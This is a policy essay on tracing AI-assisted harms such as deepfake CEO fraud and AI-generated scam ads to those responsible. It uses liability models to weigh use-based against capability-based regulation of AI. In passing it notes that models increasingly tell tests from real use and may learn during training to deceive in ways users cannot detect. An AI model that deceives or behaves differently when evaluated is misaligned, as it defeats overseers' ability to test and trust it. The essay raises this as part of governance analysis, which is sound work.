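# Tracing AI Harms to Those Responsible, and What It Means for Regulating Uses or Capabilities

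## Rules on uses, rules on capabilities, and the steps of tracing a harm

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a harm, well enough to act on it. How much proof that takes depends on the action. A website can close an account on suspicion, while a prosecutor has to convince a court. Legislators have two broad ways of limiting the damage people do with AI systems. A use-based rule attaches duties or penalties to what someone does with an AI system. A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, or because of a proxy such as the computing power used to train it, regardless of who uses the model. Attribution matters to use-based rules because a penalty for misuse deters people only if they expect to be found and held responsible. How often that happens, and for which harms, affects how much legislators can safely leave to use-based rules.

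### One scam and four possible defendants

In a pump-and-dump fraud, the organisers talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings to the people they persuaded. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, alleges in *Federal Law Enforcement in Chicago Seizes $214 Million* that seven people did this with shares of China Liberal Education Holdings, a Cayman Islands company, between November 2024 and February 2025. Some of the buyers had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for investment groups. According to *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, one advertisement appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting free trading lessons with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The buyers say the scammers made variations of this advertisement with Meta's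 own advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to rewrite an advertiser's text and alter its pictures.

Legal action has gone furthest against the alleged scammers. Prosecutors indicted all seven and seized about $214 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice has opened a fund to compensate victims. Joshua Bouck and five other investors have also filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in New York against the company that issued the shares, an investor-relations firm and a number of individuals.

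Holding the platform liable was harder. Bouck and other investors sued Meta in California, and Meta invoked Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content other people supply. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that defence because the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta's AI wrote some of the false statements. On the same day he dismissed a companion suit over a similar scam, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. In June he dismissed Bouck's suit too. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains that the allegation that overcame the Section 230 defence also led to this dismissal. If Meta had helped to make false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was in substance a securities suit, and a 1998 federal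 statute bars class actions of that type under state law. A second judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits in July.

Banks are a third candidate. Federal rules in the United States protect customers when a thief takes their money, but *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes how scammers get around those rules by tricking customers into authorising the payment themselves. The limits of banks' liability may be changing. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) reports on a case that does not depend on AI, in which Jeffrey Maas, 76, lost $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC Bank says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let Maas's suit against it go ahead.

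Lawyers call a party in the position of Meta or PNC a gatekeeper: a third party that can prevent a wrong by withholding a service or product the wrongdoer needs. A gatekeeper can often act without any attribution at all. Seeborg thought that "even a cursory look" at the Subramanian advertisement would arouse suspicion, and Meta could have refused to run it without knowing who had placed it. (Meta replied that software, not people, did the looking. Seeborg called that answer "confounding".)

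The last candidate is the developer of the AI tool, which in this case was also Meta. That overlap is unusual, and it made the plaintiffs' task much easier. If the scammers had written their advertisements with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge, the investors would probably have had no developer to name.

### A real provision of each kind

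The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is a use-based rule. It holds individuals responsible for sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) pairs it with California's SB 53, which is a capability-based rule because it addresses catastrophic risks from the most advanced, or "frontier", models. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows most clearly how a capability trigger works. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Their developers would have had to plan for, and take reasonable care against, mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

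The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Some of its duties apply only to suppliers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model took more than 10^25 operations to train. These suppliers must assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. A product built on the same model may also fall under the Act's "high-risk" rules, depending on the product's purpose, as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* explains.

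The two parts do not fit together perfectly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators added the model rules to an existing text without changing its definition of a serious incident. An incident counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, major damage to property or one of a few other listed harms. So even this reporting duty, which falls on the suppliers of certain models because of what those models are, applies only after someone has connected a harm to the model. Capability-based rules therefore reduce the need for attribution but do not always remove it.

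Use-based rules also vary in how much attribution they need. Some impose duties before any harm occurs. For example, a rule might require every bank that screens loan applicants with AI to write a risk assessment, and the regulator already knows where to find the banks. Other rules punish people after a harm occurs, and these fail when nobody can find the culprit.

### The argument for regulating use

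In January 2025, Matt Perault argued for use-based rules in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate the making of hammers. Perault (2025) finds the same pattern in the history of the internet, where legislators did not regulate the protocols underlying websites and email but held people liable for how they used those protocols. Fraud and civil-rights law already apply to conduct that involves AI. He thinks rules on model-building would burden startups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers and would not change a criminal's liability for using AI to commit fraud.

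Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, reaches a similar position because he considers the technology unpredictable. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that a test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting a model might encounter, including tools not yet invented. He would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on independent, continuous assessment of how systems behave in use.

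Parts of this argument have good support. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) also regard general-purpose AI as a poor regulatory target, because one model has so many uses that rules aimed at it may miss where the risk arises. Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by over 100 experts, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. But Stoica's objection is mostly about timing. One of his targets is the EU's high-risk regime, which requires developers to document a system's accuracy and robustness before selling it. Although that regime applies early, it is a use-based rule, because it covers systems according to their intended purpose.

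Both arguments assume that somebody can find the wrongdoer. Perault writes that "the perpetrator is held liable", and Stoica that society should "assign liability for the harm". A hammer attack usually happens in one place, among people the local police can question, but the person behind a cloned voice on a telephone may be on another continent. Perault concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information better. These changes would help where the evidence exists but officials lack the skill to use it. They would help much less where the offender has left no usable trail or lives where no court will act, and neither author says what should happen then. The answer depends on the probability of being held responsible, which is central to the formal model of liability and regulation in the next section.

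### The argument against, and a third option

Critics of use-based rules say that some risks come from the model itself and cannot be dealt with one use at a time. One witness told Canadian parliamentarians that nobody can count the applications of a system like ChatGPT, and that for the more extreme risks, policing them individually is a losing game of "whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), add that a model would acquire a tendency to deceive during training, and that its users could neither detect nor correct it. They also dispute that use-based rules are less burdensome, citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on access to jobs, credit or other services. On their reading, a business that advertised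 a vacancy on social media might have had to write both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Markus Anderljung, Julian Hazell and Moritz von Knebel go further and argue that outright restrictions on capabilities are sometimes warranted.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also see problems with rules triggered by a model's characteristics. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Much of its strength came from the computing power it used while answering, which a threshold for training does not count. A rule that referred directly to dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

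They would regulate the company instead. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The duties could extend beyond the properties of a model to include guarding algorithmic secrets and vetting staff to prevent sabotage of internal systems. The precedent is banking, where a single lapse in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug that has shipped, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of its maker's later actions.

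This proposal helps with attribution because a regulator can identify the firms from their financial accounts before anything has gone wrong. But a billion-dollar threshold leaves out the scammer, as well as a small company that modifies an open-weight model and sells it to scammers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud is already illegal, and they aim their proposal instead at frontier risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons.

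### The four steps of attribution

Holding someone responsible for a harm takes four steps, and a case can stop at any of them:

1. Noticing the harm.
2. Tracing it to an account, tool or source.
3. Identifying the person or organisation behind it.
4. Bringing them to account.

Offenders are held responsible only if every step succeeds. If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration, only about a quarter of offenders would be held responsible.

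A victim who has lost a life's savings can easily notice the harm, but noticing harms across a whole society is harder. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-made content for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Without a count of the harms, nobody can say what share of them ends in a conviction. Other harms are difficult to recognise even in individual cases. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of psychological harm from chatbots, where addiction can look like enthusiasm, many influences act on a person at once, and often only the suspected company controls the data that would settle the matter.

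In the China Liberal case, the middle steps went well, and investigators traced the harm to named people and a very large sum of money. But the last step can fail for reasons unrelated to evidence, as it did here. Meta's identity was never in doubt, and the investors still lost because the statute protects defendants whether or not they are known. Cost stops other cases. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a harm spread over many people may be large in total but too small for any one of them to justify a lawsuit.

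### Tracing a harm to the user or to the developer

In an AI system's supply chain, upstream parties supply models, chips or computing power, and downstream parties deploy or use the models. Tracing a harm to a downstream user requires different evidence from tracing it to an upstream developer.

A fraud case announced in November 2026 shows how little an investigator may need to know about AI to trace a harm to the user. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with tricking employees into wiring about $129 million by imitating the voices or images of chief executives and lawyers on calls. Police had arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom, and extradition requests were pending. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists the counts: wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and the related conspiracies.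 All of these are crimes with or without AI. The official announcement does not name the tools, and prosecutors may never need to identify them to get a conviction.

Anyone bringing a claim against the tools' developer would first have to prove that the callers used AI, then establish whose model it was, and then show that the model made a difference. The third step could be the hardest, because a court would have to separate the effect of a cloned voice from the effect of the rest of the deception. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* draws on the indictment to describe the other elements: a nondisclosure agreement, an email sent in the chief executive's name through an electronic signature service, and a handwritten script that told the fake lawyer what to say if an employee asked who else had signed.

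Bouck's lawyers had more evidence to work with, since the advertisements ran on the systems of the company whose AI had allegedly written them. They could also cite an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10 percent a week, and the tool added lines of its own, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The experiment is decent evidence of what the tool will produce, but it does not establish that the tool wrote any particular sentence in the Subramanian advertisement. Proving that at trial would have required Meta's own records or some other evidence of provenance (where a piece of content, code or genetic material came from).

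Tracing a harm to a model sometimes helps identify the person who used it. If the developer runs the model as an online service, knowing which model a scammer used may lead investigators to an account and then a name. If the model is open-weight, investigators can't trace the harm past the developer, who has no record of who downloaded a copy from a third party or what they did with it.

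## How the chance of being held responsible decides between liability and regulation

Legislators can make people answer for harm after they cause it, or require precautions in advance. The economist Steven Shavell modeled when each method does better. He published the model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) and revised it in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). He was writing about accidents such as dam collapses and asbestos exposure, but his model is useful here because one of its variables is the chance that whoever caused a harm escapes responsibility for it.

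In the model, liability means paying for harm afterwards, and regulation means meeting a standard of care before being allowed to act. Regulation in this sense includes both SB 1047's duties on developers and any use-based rule that applies before harm occurs.

### The model

A party chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more makes harm less likely, though each extra unit helps less than the one before. If p(x) is the probability of harm and h is its size, the total cost to society is x + p(x)·h. The ideal level of care minimizes this sum, so a party that could do more harm ought to take more care.

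A party that faces only liability does a different sum. It expects to be held responsible with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever of the two is smaller. If q is 1 and the party can pay in full, this is the same as society's sum, and the party takes ideal care without anyone telling it to. Otherwise it takes too little. A party with a 50% chance of answering for $100,000 of harm behaves as if the harm were $50,000.

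Shavell assumes that the regulator knows how harms are spread across the population but can't tell how much harm each party could do, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a party posing the average harm, which is too strict for the less dangerous parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

So liability leaves everyone too careless, while regulation sets the wrong level of care for anyone who isn't average. Regulation is better if q or y is low enough, because the standard works equally well whatever their values, or if the parties are sufficiently alike. Liability is better if the parties differ widely in the harm they could do and most of them can expect to be caught and to pay. Using both is often better than using either alone, because the regulator can relax the standard, still requiring some care from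 parties that would otherwise take almost none, and rely on liability to make the more dangerous ones take more. But once q or y is very low, nobody does more than the standard requires, so adding liability changes nothing.

Shavell gives an example in which harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. The best single regulatory standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than that standard when parties have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, or assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance. Regulation does better when they have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance. If the regulator can combine the standard with liability, the best standard drops to $70 in the $80,000 case and $76 in the $70,000 case, but stays at $86.12 in the $60,000 case because liability is too weak to help.

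Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows this pattern. If someone fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage, it is clear who did it, and the law relies on liability. If a worker develops lung cancer, it may be impossible to tell whether the workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it, and the law relies much more on regulation. Perault's example of a hammer attack resembles the tree case. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), adds administrative costs, which the model leaves out. These favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid whether or not it does.

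### An example that isolates q

Shavell's three cases change assets and the chance of suit (q) together, so it is hard to see how much q matters by itself. The example below uses invented numbers and varies only q. Everyone in it can pay in full.

Suppose a party that spends x units on care causes harm with probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x). A party that spends nothing is certain to cause harm, one unit of care halves the probability, and three units cut it to a quarter. Suppose also that there are two equally common types of party, together called the unequal group, one that would do 16 units of harm and one that would do 144.

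An extra unit of care costs 1 and reduces expected harm by h/(1 + x)². The cost equals the reduction when x = √h − 1, so ideal care is 3 for the less dangerous type and 11 for the more dangerous type. Adding the cost of care to the remaining expected harm gives 7 and 23, for an average of 15, which is the lowest any policy can achieve.

The regulator knows only the average harm of 80 and sets a standard of √80 − 1, or about 7.9. Total costs then average about 16.9.

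Under liability, a party that would cause harm h and has a chance q of being held responsible acts as if the harm were qh. It spends √(qh) − 1, or nothing if qh is below 1. As long as both types spend something, the average total cost is 8(√q + 1/√q) − 1, where 8 is the average of √16 and √144. This cost is the ideal 15 when q = 1 and rises as q falls. It reaches 16.9, the cost under regulation, when q is about 0.38, so liability is better than regulation only when q is above that level.

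If the two types would instead do 64 and 100 units of harm, average harm hardly changes, at 82, but the parties are much more alike. A single standard of about 8.1 is nearly right for both, since their ideal levels of care are 7 and 9. Regulation now costs about 17.1, compared with a minimum of 17.0, and liability does better only if q exceeds about 0.80.

| Policy | Average cost, harms of 16 and 144 | Average cost, harms of 64 and 100 |
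|---|---|---|
| One regulatory standard | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Liability, q = 1 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Liability, q = 0.5 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| Liability, q = 0.1 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Liability, q = 0.02 | 50.8 | 63.9 |

The example also shows why using liability and regulation together can help. At q = 0.5 in the unequal group, the regulator can lower the standard to 3, which is exactly right for the less dangerous type. The more dangerous type still spends about 7.5 for fear of liability. The average cost falls to 15.7, lower than under either method alone. Below a q of about 0.33, the combination is no longer worthwhile, and the regulator should go back to a standard of 7.9.

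The thresholds above assume strict liability, under which a party pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a party that took ideal care pays nothing, which gives it more reason to take care. In this example, every party would then choose ideal care as long as q was above 0.25. However, *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) points out that a careless defendant can often argue that the accident would have happened anyway. When the model includes that defence, the thresholds return to 0.38 and 0.80, so negligence works no better than strict liability when q is low.

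The comparison between the two groups is relevant to AI, although the thresholds themselves are not. People who use a general-purpose model range from students to fraudsters, and a single standard of care would fit few of them. Frontier developers are much more alike, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to study each one separately, which Shavell's regulator cannot do. On this consideration alone, liability suits users better than it suits frontier developers.

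However, regulators may not know even the average harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules set in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people are using a system. This is a real weakness of regulation, but its importance depends on how much regulators know compared with everyone else. Shavell extends the model to a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties do not. If the parties underestimate the danger, they take even less care under liability, which strengthens the case for a standard. If they overestimate it, they may take enough care, or more than enough, without regulation.

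### Multiplying the four steps

Suppose that noticing, tracing, identifying and bringing to account succeed in 50%, 40%, 50% and 20% of the cases that reach each step. Then

q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

These rates are also invented; the sections on fraud and cyberattacks cover real ones. At q = 0.02, liability costs about 50.8 on average in the unequal group, three times as much as regulation. The less dangerous type takes no care because its expected liability is only 0.32, less than the cost of one unit of care. The more dangerous type spends 0.7 on care when it should spend 11.

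Improving only one step would not raise q enough for liability to work. If authorities held every identified offender responsible, q would rise only to 0.10. For q to reach 0.38 with four equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed about 79% of the time.

An injurer can also escape liability when everyone knows who caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the term "disappearing defendant" for any injurer who is never held liable, including when victims decide that a lawsuit costs too much, cannot prove causation, or miss a legal deadline. Some proposed reforms try to raise q, the chance of being held responsible, in such cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes proposals under which a court would presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer or deployer showed otherwise. This presumption would help a victim who can name the company but cannot prove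 what its model did, though it would not make an anonymous scammer easier to hold responsible.

Shavell's model probably overstates how well liability works against deliberate harm. It gives every party the same chance q of being held responsible, and no way to change it. A criminal can lower q by routing payments through other people's accounts or by choosing tools that keep no records. The people most intent on causing harm have the most reason to do this, so their q is likely to be below average.

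### Why larger penalties cannot make up the difference

If courts catch only half of those who cause a harm, they could make each one they catch pay double. More generally, if h is the harm and q is the chance of being held responsible, a penalty of h/q brings the expected penalty back to h, and the party again takes ideal care. A penalty deters a deliberate crime if q times the penalty exceeds what the offender stands to gain. In theory, then, a low q is no obstacle, because legislators can always raise the penalty.

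The multiplied penalty is hard to collect. At q = 0.02, it has to be fifty times the harm. For a loss like the $390,000 that Jeffrey Maas suffered, that comes to $19.5 million, and few scammers have that much money that a court can reach. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause judgment-proof. With a multiplied penalty, the expected payment is q·min(h/q, y), where h is the harm and y is the party's assets, so it can never exceed q·y. A party that could do 144 units of harm and has assets of exactly 144 has an expected payment of 2.88 at q = 0.02, with or without the multiplier.

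Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that a legal cap on damages makes even a rich firm judgment-proof. They cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which limited an onshore facility's liability to $350 million when they wrote, and a Florida law that limited certain claims against government agencies to $100,000.

Prison can punish people who have no money. Shavell (1986) considers it for that reason in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, but notes that it is costly to impose. Courts also cannot lengthen sentences indefinitely to make up for offenders who are never caught. If the fair sentence for a fraud were two years, multiplying it by fifty would make it 100 years. And if small frauds already carried the maximum sentence, longer sentences could not be used to discourage large ones. Very severe penalties also do more harm when the wrong person is convicted, which is more likely when the evidence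 of identity is poor.

### Harms too large for anyone to pay

A party can be judgment-proof even when its identity is known. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may build a plant it should not, or spend too little on safety.

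The earlier formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company could cause 10,000 units of harm, has assets of 100, and is certain to be held responsible. Ideally it would spend 99 on care, for a total cost of 199. Instead it spends only 9, and the total cost is 1,009. Liability fails badly here even with perfect attribution, so the case for regulating catastrophic risks in advance does not depend on showing that attribution is weak. One could defend a bill like SB 1047 by the size of the harm alone.

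A small company can be unable to pay for the harm it causes even when that harm is not a catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among companies that sell legal services performed by AI, many of which are young and have little money.

Low assets and a low q do not always have the same effect, although Shavell's model treats them alike. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two are equivalent only if precautions affect just the probability of an accident and are not paid for out of the funds that would compensate victims. Suppose instead that a firm with $10 million spends $1 million of it on precautions and then has an accident that bankrupts it. Its victims collect $9 million instead of $10 million, so the precautions have cost the firm nothing. This can lead some firms to take more than ideal care. A low q tends to make firms take too little,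 so the two failures may partly cancel out.

They find a worse result for precautions that only make an accident less severe, such as lifeboats. A firm that expects any accident to bankrupt it has no reason to buy lifeboats unless they would reduce the damage enough to keep it solvent, so it takes either full care or none. For AI, this might apply to measures that contain a failure once it has begun, which an almost insolvent company would have little financial reason to fund.

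Shavell discusses several remedies, including laws that require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. An asset requirement would exclude small firms that could afford the expected cost of their accidents but not the cost of the worst case. With required insurance, the firm takes ideal care if the insurer can observe how careful it is and sets the premium to match. If the insurer can't, the firm may take less care than it would have taken uninsured, because its own assets are no longer at stake.

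*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this to frontier AI. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could make developers safer but doubts that the market will achieve this unaided. He recommends a legal requirement designed to bring about one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies tend to exclude. Shavell's analysis suggests that the scheme depends on whether this insurer could judge a developer's precautions well enough, which is uncertain. Insurance also does little about a low q. An insurer pays only when somebody holds its customer liable, so a firm whose harms nobody can trace will look like a good risk.

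### Attackers who hide behind likelier suspects

So far q has been simply the chance of getting caught. But investigators also blame the wrong people, which affects deterrence in less obvious ways. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a country that may come under cyberattack from several others and must decide whether to retaliate on uncertain evidence.

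The defender can make three kinds of mistake. A detection failure is an attack the defender never notices. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetence and domestic sabotage. Misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A false alarm is a report of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

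In this model, an attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. If it is likely to be punished whether or not it attacks, it may as well attack. Punishing the innocent therefore weakens deterrence, besides being unjust.

The defender retaliates only if it is confident enough that it has identified the attacker. If one country begins to attack more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others can then attack at lower risk, so they attack more too. Some attackers also try to make the defender blame someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

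Better attribution usually helps in this model. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can correctly identify. Even missing an attack is better than detecting it and blaming the wrong country. But Baliga and colleagues find two kinds of improvement that can make matters worse.

One of these is detecting more attacks without being able to tell who launched them. In their example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on it, and Saudi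 Arabia attacks more. This makes the evidence that points to Israel less certain too. In the end, both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates.

Refining evidence that was already good enough to act on can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that an alarm sounds after 75% of North Korean attacks but also in 25% of periods without one, and that the United States is willing to retaliate if it is at least half sure North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and half of its attacks bring retaliation. American analysts then discover code that proves North Korea was responsible, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, so the United States is more reluctant to act on it. North Korea's attack rate rises to a third, and the chance that an attack brings retaliation falls from 50% to about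 42%. Something similar could happen with watermarks (hidden statistical signals in AI output) if investigators came to treat the lack of one as a sign that no AI was involved.

A defender can avoid some of this by committing to a policy in advance. In another of their examples, a single attacker strikes at every opportunity when the defender decides case by case. The defender does better by announcing that it will ignore middling evidence and retaliate against strong evidence 75% of the time, up from 50%. The attacker then strikes at only a quarter of its opportunities.

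These results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect. A secret improvement in detection cannot hurt the defender. The results matter most when there are only a few plausible suspects, as with large cyberattacks by states. Thousands of people run online scams, so one more active scammer hardly changes how suspicious the others look. For fraud, Shavell's simpler treatment of q is probably accurate enough.

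### Offenders who ignore the standard

In the worked example, regulation easily beats liability when q is 0.02. But Shavell assumes that parties must meet the standard before they can act at all, and says in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in an essential way. That is reasonable for chemical plants and banks, which have addresses, licences and something to lose. Even if everyone who ignored the standard took no care, regulation would still do better than liability in the unequal group at q = 0.02, as long as at least about 46% of each type complied.

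Malicious users are different because the people who ignore the standard are the ones who do the damage. A scammer who already breaks the law against fraud will not comply with a rule requiring a risk assessment. If nobody complies, the average cost in the unequal group is 80, worse than the 50.8 under very weak liability. Penalties for non-compliance don't solve this, since the authorities would have to find the scammer to impose them, and q would still be 0.02.

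Where q is low because offenders are hidden or out of reach, regulation therefore helps only if it binds a gatekeeper that the regulator can find and that has a business it doesn't want to risk. This could be a bank that can delay a transfer or a developer that can refuse to provide a service. Shavell's 1986 paper similarly suggests extending liability to parties that have assets of their own and can control what the injurer does. A developer has that kind of control over a model it runs on its own servers, but very little over a copy that a scammer has already downloaded.

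## Fraud: tracing AI-assisted scams to the scammer

Shavell's model shows why the chance of being held responsible matters, but not how large it is. Fraud is a good place to look for an estimate, because the victim usually notices that money is missing and a bank usually knows which account received it.

### The Arup case

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in the United Kingdom. According to the South China Morning Post, the employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, and over a week made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) and other outlets first identified Arup as the victim in May.

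Police believe the meeting was a recording. Hong Kong's security secretary said in *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators in June 2024, that the fraudsters had made it from public video clips and recordings of the CFO's voice. Nobody on the screen responded to the employee. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent their remaining instructions through a messaging app.

Arup noticed the harm too late to stop it. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), all 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report on 29 January.

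Tracing should have been fairly easy at first. The fraud left an email, a video call, chat messages and five Hong Kong account numbers. An email or messaging company can often supply the network address and phone number behind an account, but a careful criminal disguises the address and uses a number registered to someone else. Hong Kong has fully enforced real-name registration of SIM cards since February 2023. Even so, about 3.67 million prepaid cards had lost their registration for breaking the rules by August 2025, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of October 2025.

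Bank records are better evidence, since a bank has to ask for its customer's name, but that name often belongs to a money mule, someone who has lent, rented or sold an account to criminals. Hong Kong police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of 2025, and about 70% of them were mules. Some mules do not know that they are helping criminals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, a summary of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes a case in which a house buyer wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was the victim of a different scam and had been instructed to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

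Criminals often convert the money into cryptocurrency next. Investigators can still follow it on a blockchain, a public ledger that lists transfers between numbered addresses but not the owners' names. To get a name, they generally need the money to reach an exchange that has checked its customers' identities and will comply with a court order.

Officials have publicly traced the Arup money only as far as the five bank accounts. The case was still under investigation in June 2024, and police do not appear to have announced an arrest in it since. In June 2026 they arrested 69 people over the laundering of HK$200 million. That sum matches Arup's loss, but probably by coincidence, because *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud* (Yu, 2026) describes the money as the proceeds of investment scams.

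Hong Kong police had solved one of the three deepfake frauds reported to them by the end of May 2024. In that case, a local gang had used a face-swapping program and stolen identities to apply for loans, and police arrested nine people, including the ringleader. The two unsolved cases, Arup's and a similar one at another British-based firm, cost HK$204 million in total, the South China Morning Post reported. The solved case involved HK$200,000, about 0.1% of the amount for all three.

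The gang's location may explain the difference better than its technology does. Hong Kong police also caught a group that used deepfakes in romance scams against victims as far away as India, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the group was headquartered in Hong Kong.

### When investigators reach a name

The $129 million impersonation case in New York resembles Arup's, but the investigation has gone much further. In *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, Woollacott (2026) reports that the callers usually targeted accounts staff and, as at Arup, asked for help with a confidential transaction. According to Bot Mutiny, the money went to accounts in nine countries and then into cryptocurrency. Investigators still identified three suspects, though two of them allegedly laundered the money rather than making the calls.

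One likely reason is scale. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the indictment accuses the men of targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. Each attempt gives investigators another chance to catch them. If every fraud carried an independent 2% risk of arrest, someone who committed 100 of them would have an 87% chance of being arrested at least once. But the risks are not independent, because a scammer living in a country that will not extradite remains protected however many of the frauds are investigated.

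Spain and the United Kingdom, where police arrested these suspects, do extradite to the United States. Moving money seems to be the part of a fraud that most exposes people to getting caught, and launderers also appear in an older type of case. Four people went to prison for a scheme that stole more than $38 million through fraudulent business emails, and two of them had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants*.

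### How many scams involve AI

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It classified 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

The figure includes any complaint in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but a complaint can meet this definition without anyone examining a recording or identifying a tool.

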